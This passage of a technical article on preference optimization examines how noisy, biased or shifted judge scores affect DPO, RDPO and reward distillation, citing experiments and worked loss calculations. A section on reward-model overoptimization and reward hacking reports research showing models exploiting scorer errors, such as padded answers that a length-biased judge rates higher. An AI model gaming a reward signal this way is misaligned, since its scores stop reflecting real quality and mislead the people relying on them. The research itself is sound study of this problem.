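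*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about variants of DPO. None improved significantly on the original, which averaged 49.8%. The best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of variants tested. The paper estimates that changing the loss usually shifts scores by about one point, compared with about 10 for the type of training and 50 for the size of the model. However, a comparison in which a four-point lead is not significant has limited precision, so moderate differences between losses could still exist. Pang and colleagues also found that many variants, including KTO, did not beat standard DPO, although they report a gain of about six points for their own method.

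Unequal tuning is less of a concern for Zhang and colleagues' main comparison than for their baselines. They tried three values of $\beta$ and three batch sizes, chose the pair that worked best for ordinary DPO, and used the same pair for the augmented data. If anything, this favors ordinary DPO, at least at the one learning rate they used.

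## What happens when the scores are wrong?

A preference pair is correct as long as its two scores are in the right order. If a judge gives a 4 to a response that deserved an 8, and the other response got a 9, the label is still right, but a method that uses the scores trains on the mistake. This is a good reason to discard the scores, though how much protection that gives depends on the kind of error.

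### Noise, ties and shifting scales

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair, and the figure was above 20% for eight pairs. The order of the answers varied at random, so some of these differences may reflect a preference for one position.

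Noise in the scores is most likely to flip the preference label when two responses are close in quality. Suppose each score equals the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The judge then misranks responses with true scores of 9 and 8 in 24% of cases, but almost never misranks responses with true scores of 9 and 1. Averaging four independent gradings of each response would reduce the error rate for the closer pair from 24% to 8%.

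When noise reverses the order of the 9 and the 8, the recorded gap is usually small, 0.83 on average. A loss that fits the gap then has only a small target in the wrong direction, while DPO treats the worse response as the clear winner. Even noisy scores are therefore useful, because a small gap is a sign that the label may be wrong.

Coarse scales distort small gaps. Rounding to whole numbers turns 8.4 and 8.6 into an 8 and a 9, and turns 8.6 and 9.4 into a tie. But direct comparison handles ties worse than separate scoring does. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both responses the same score in 85–93% of cases when scoring them separately, but returned a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly. DPO can't record a tie, so a dataset's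 builders must drop tied pairs or pick a winner arbitrarily.

A judge's entire scoring scale can also shift. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a case involving a financial assistant. After the assistant's judge received one new example of a four-point answer, its scores for unrelated answers changed. The paper found similar effects from changing the order of the rubric, the labels of the score levels, or the score attached to a reference answer.

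Suppose a judge scores every response to one prompt two points too low. The order of the responses and the gaps between them are still right, but a method that writes scores into the prompt will label a response worth a 9 as a 7. Reward models trained only on pairs are prone to this error, because their loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt and doesn't keep the level of scores consistent across prompts. Zhang and colleagues linearly rescale reward-model scores to a range of 1 to 10, which can't correct the error if the same transformation applies to every prompt.

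Some errors always favor the same kind of answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which studies these biases in a judge's internal activations, identifies length as a dominant confound in earlier work. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers that a judge had disliked to test the effects of wordiness, assertiveness and flattery. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared answers directly, but in only 9% when the ranking came from separate scores. They conclude that separate scoring is more robust, which supports building preference pairs from scores rather than asking a judge to pick a winner. UltraFeedback's aspect scores fall between these two methods because GPT-4 scored four responses side by side.

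### One mis-scored pair

In this example, responses A and B deserve scores of 9 and 8. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the model toward A at the start of training, with $\beta_1 = \beta$ for RDPO. A negative number is a push toward B.

| Judge's scores for A and B | Chosen response | DPO | RDPO | Distillation | Distillation's target for A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 (correct) | A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 2 | 1 |
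| 9 and 4 | A | 0.50 | 0.99 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 and 8 | B, from the same scores | −0.50 | −0.95 | −6 | −3 |
| 5 and 8 | A, from a separate rater | 0.50 | 0.05 | −6 | −3 |

In the second row, the error doesn't affect DPO but makes distillation push five times too hard. In the third row, every loss trains the model to prefer the worse response. Distillation pushes hard at first but stops when the gap reaches 3, while DPO and RDPO never stop pushing.

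The last row shows how RDPO differs from distillation. RDPO always pushes the model toward the response labeled as better, so a wrong score with a correct label only makes the pair count for less. Distillation ignores the label and follows the score.

With reward-augmented data, the same errors cause the model to learn the wrong quality level for a response. If A is scored 9 and B is scored 4, the model learns to treat B as an example of a 4, although B deserved an 8. It learns to treat A, the better response, as an example of a 5 when the scores are 5 and 8. In that case, the record with a goal of 8 still correctly favors B, because B deserved an 8.

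The effect at a goal of 10 depends on how the model generalizes. If its preference switches halfway between the two scores, training on the correct scores puts the switch at 8.5, so the model favors A at a goal of 10. Training on scores of 5 and 8 puts the switch at 6.5, so the model favors B at that goal.

### A weak scorer and a strong one

Zhang and colleagues tested their method with two reward models of very different strength. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters and compares responses in pairs. ArmoRM has 8 billion and was then among the best on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of 19,800 UltraFeedback prompts, and each reward model's best and worst responses to a prompt formed a preference pair. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0.

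| Scorer | Training data | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Unadjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No preference training | 22.92 | 23.15 |
| PairRM | Ordinary pairs | 41.76 | 45.79 |
| PairRM | Augmented, chosen score only | 44.72 | 44.70 |
| PairRM | Augmented, both scores | 48.20 | 53.17 |
| ArmoRM | Ordinary pairs | 42.32 | 42.79 |
| ArmoRM | Augmented, chosen score only | 48.73 | 45.36 |

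The best augmented version beat ordinary DPO by 6.4 points with either scorer, so the method doesn't seem to need a strong one. With PairRM, though, more than half of that lead came from the reversed records. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak scorer often rejects good responses, and the reversed records keep the model from unlearning them.

But a reversed record uses the same scores as the original, so if PairRM's scores for a pair are wrong, both records contain the error. The benefit may instead come from the two records cancelling each other, which limits the damage from a wrong label without correcting it.

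The comparison between scorers is less certain. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM improved ordinary DPO by only 0.6 points here, but by 11.7 points in the results that Fan and colleagues compiled for the same starting model. Zhang and colleagues also don't report ArmoRM with both scores, so we can't tell whether reversed records would have helped or hurt with a good scorer.

### Swapped, noisy and missing scores

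Viano and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with RDPO after swapping the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10% or 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs. Performance fell quickly as the share of swaps grew when $\beta_1 = 1/40$, which makes RDPO rely heavily on the scores, but hardly changed when $\beta_1 = 1/10$.

Both runs used $\beta = 0.1$, so the loss multiplies the score gap by 4 at high trust and by 1 at low trust. For a score of 9 against a score of 8, the initial push toward the chosen response is as follows.

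| Trust in scores | Correct scores | Swapped scores |
|---|---|---|
| Low ($\beta_1 = 1/10$) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| High ($\beta_1 = 1/40$) | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At high trust, a swapped pair hardly affects training, so swapping 30% of the scores is a little like discarding 30% of the data. Swapping could do more harm where the model learns from many similar pairs whose labels disagree. If 73% of raters prefer the response scored 9 and the scores are then swapped, RDPO's best implicit reward gap is 0 at low trust and −3 at high trust.

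The test was easier for RDPO than real scoring errors would be, because Viano and colleagues swapped the scores but kept the original, correct labels. A judge that had really made these mistakes would have reversed UltraFeedback's labels too. Lower trust in the scores had also done better on Zephyr-7B when the scores were uncorrupted (23.4% against 17.8% on AlpacaEval), so some of its advantage may not come from robustness.

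A second test added zero-mean random noise to the scores. On Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models, the two settings performed about equally when the noise was small, and the setting with lower trust in the scores did better when the noise was large. The test didn't cover systematic bias, which, unlike this noise, doesn't average out over many pairs.

Missing scores are easier to handle than wrong ones. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the pairs had no scores. In theory, the error bound depends on the number of pairs with scores, and losing half of them raises it by a factor of about 1.4 when the scores provide most of the information. The proof assumes that scores go missing at random. That assumption would fail if, for example, a judge skipped the hardest prompts.

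### Distilling from several reward models

If nobody knows which reward model is right, a model can train against several at once. Fisch and colleagues start from a family $\mathcal S$ of plausible reward models and maximize the improvement over the reference model according to whichever member rates it lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal S}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

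Liu and colleagues base their supervised term on pessimism, which here means relying only on a gain that holds under every reward model. If one reward model scores a pair of responses 9 and 1 and another scores them 9 and 8, the best policy follows the second, because its 1-point gain is the only one that holds under both models.

Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution is the optimal policy for one reward model in the family, the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference model. The result seems to require that the family include averages of its members. If one reward model scores two responses 9 and 8 and the other scores them 8 and 9, the objective is highest when the policy matches the reference model, and that policy is optimal only for the average of the two reward models.

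In training, they replace this objective with a simpler loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{r\in\mathcal S}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r,\pi_\theta) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

For each batch, the model fits whichever reward model its implicit rewards already match best. The KL term runs in the opposite direction from usual, so it heavily penalizes the model for assigning very low probability to responses that the reference model would give. This constrains absolute probabilities, which fitting the reward gap alone doesn't do.

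One test of this used summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model, trained on human preferences, relabeled all the pairs and later scored the results. Each training set contained 30,000 of these pairs, and the longer summary won in 20% to 80% of them, depending on the set. Sets that favored short summaries were the hardest to learn from, because the oracle tended to give long ones higher scores.

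For each set, the researchers compared DPO and IPO with distillation from a single reward model and with pessimistic distillation from five. They trained the five on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, so that the models would differ in how much they rewarded length.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and distillation from the family of five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with the KL term but without distillation did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that the finite targets were important.

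The family of reward models seems to have worked by offsetting the length bias in the training data. When the data favored short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on pairs favoring long summaries. But building such a family required knowing that length was the problem. A family made from checkpoints of a single training run brought no improvement.

The experiment also tests only bias that comes from which pairs are in the sample. The oracle labeled every pair, so all the labels were correct by its standard. A judge that overrates long answers would label some pairs wrongly, and five reward models trained on its labels could all share the error.

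Without such a bias, the gains were small. On Anthropic's Helpful data, distillation from the family of five reward models won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### Exploiting the scorer's errors

Scores could make a model worse at its real task by giving it a more detailed target to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a reward model on labels from a fixed "gold" reward model that stood in for humans. They found that optimizing the learned reward too far can lower the gold reward. Sun and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced their true reward with a learned one.

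Removing scores doesn't prevent overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries, using DPO, IPO and another pairwise loss called SLiC. With every loss, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. With weak KL constraints, the win rate often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

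They describe the win rate with the same formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, where $u$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants:

$$R(u) = u\,(a - b\log u)$$

The curve peaks at $\log u = a/b - 1$. IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO, which gives some support for finite targets. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop overoptimization. Smaller models also relied more on length, which explained more of the variation in their implicit rewards.

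Chance errors in the labels can be enough to produce a poor policy. In an example from Rashidinejad and Tian, a good response appears in most of the comparisons, and a poor one appears once and wins by luck. DPO, IPO and SimPO then give the poor response too much probability, however strongly they are regularized. About 10% of the time, the resulting policy's average reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, with rewards between 0 and 1.

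Whether scores make exploitation worse depends on the size of the error. If a reward model adds half a point for every 100 words, and one of two equally good answers is 200 words longer, the longer answer scores one point higher. DPO widens the implicit reward gap between them without limit, but distillation stops at a gap of 1. If the answers differ by 1,600 words, the false gap is 8, and distillation starts with a push eight times as strong, while DPO gives both pairs the same initial push. Fitting the gap reduces the harm from small errors but concentrates training on the largest ones.

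No experiment here isolates this difference using a judge known to be biased. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found no consistent sign of reward hacking when DPO trained a model on responses that had been improved using a single reward model. Test scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed little, and truthfulness didn't fall systematically, but these tests wouldn't detect padded answers.

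*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training, meaning DPO with a larger $\beta$, worsens reward hacking when a reasoning model is later trained online.

### Which errors remain in the pairs

Preference pairs built from biased scores inherit the bias whenever the error changes which response wins. Discarding the scores and keeping only the pairs removes errors that don't change the winner, but it can also create new ones.

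| Error | Pair label | Score gap | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores for a prompt are too low by the same amount | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| Scores for a prompt are too spread out | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| One score is wrong, but the order is right | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| One score is wrong and reverses the order | Remains, as a total win | Remains, limited by the recorded gap | Remains |
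| Equally good responses get equal scores | Needs an arbitrary winner | Correctly recorded as zero | Correctly recorded as equal |
| Long answers score too high | Remains where length changes the winner | Remains where lengths differ | Remains |

The last column applies when the method uses the scores unchanged. QRPO converts the scores to quantiles, which removes the first two errors if the same judge scores the reference responses in the same way.

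Pairing the best-scoring response with the worst can also add errors. Suppose five responses are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best score will then exceed the worst by 2.3 points on average. DPO treats the best-scoring response as certainly better, and distillation fits the false gap. Scoring the two responses again independently would give an average gap of zero, but averaging the old and new scores would leave half the false gap.
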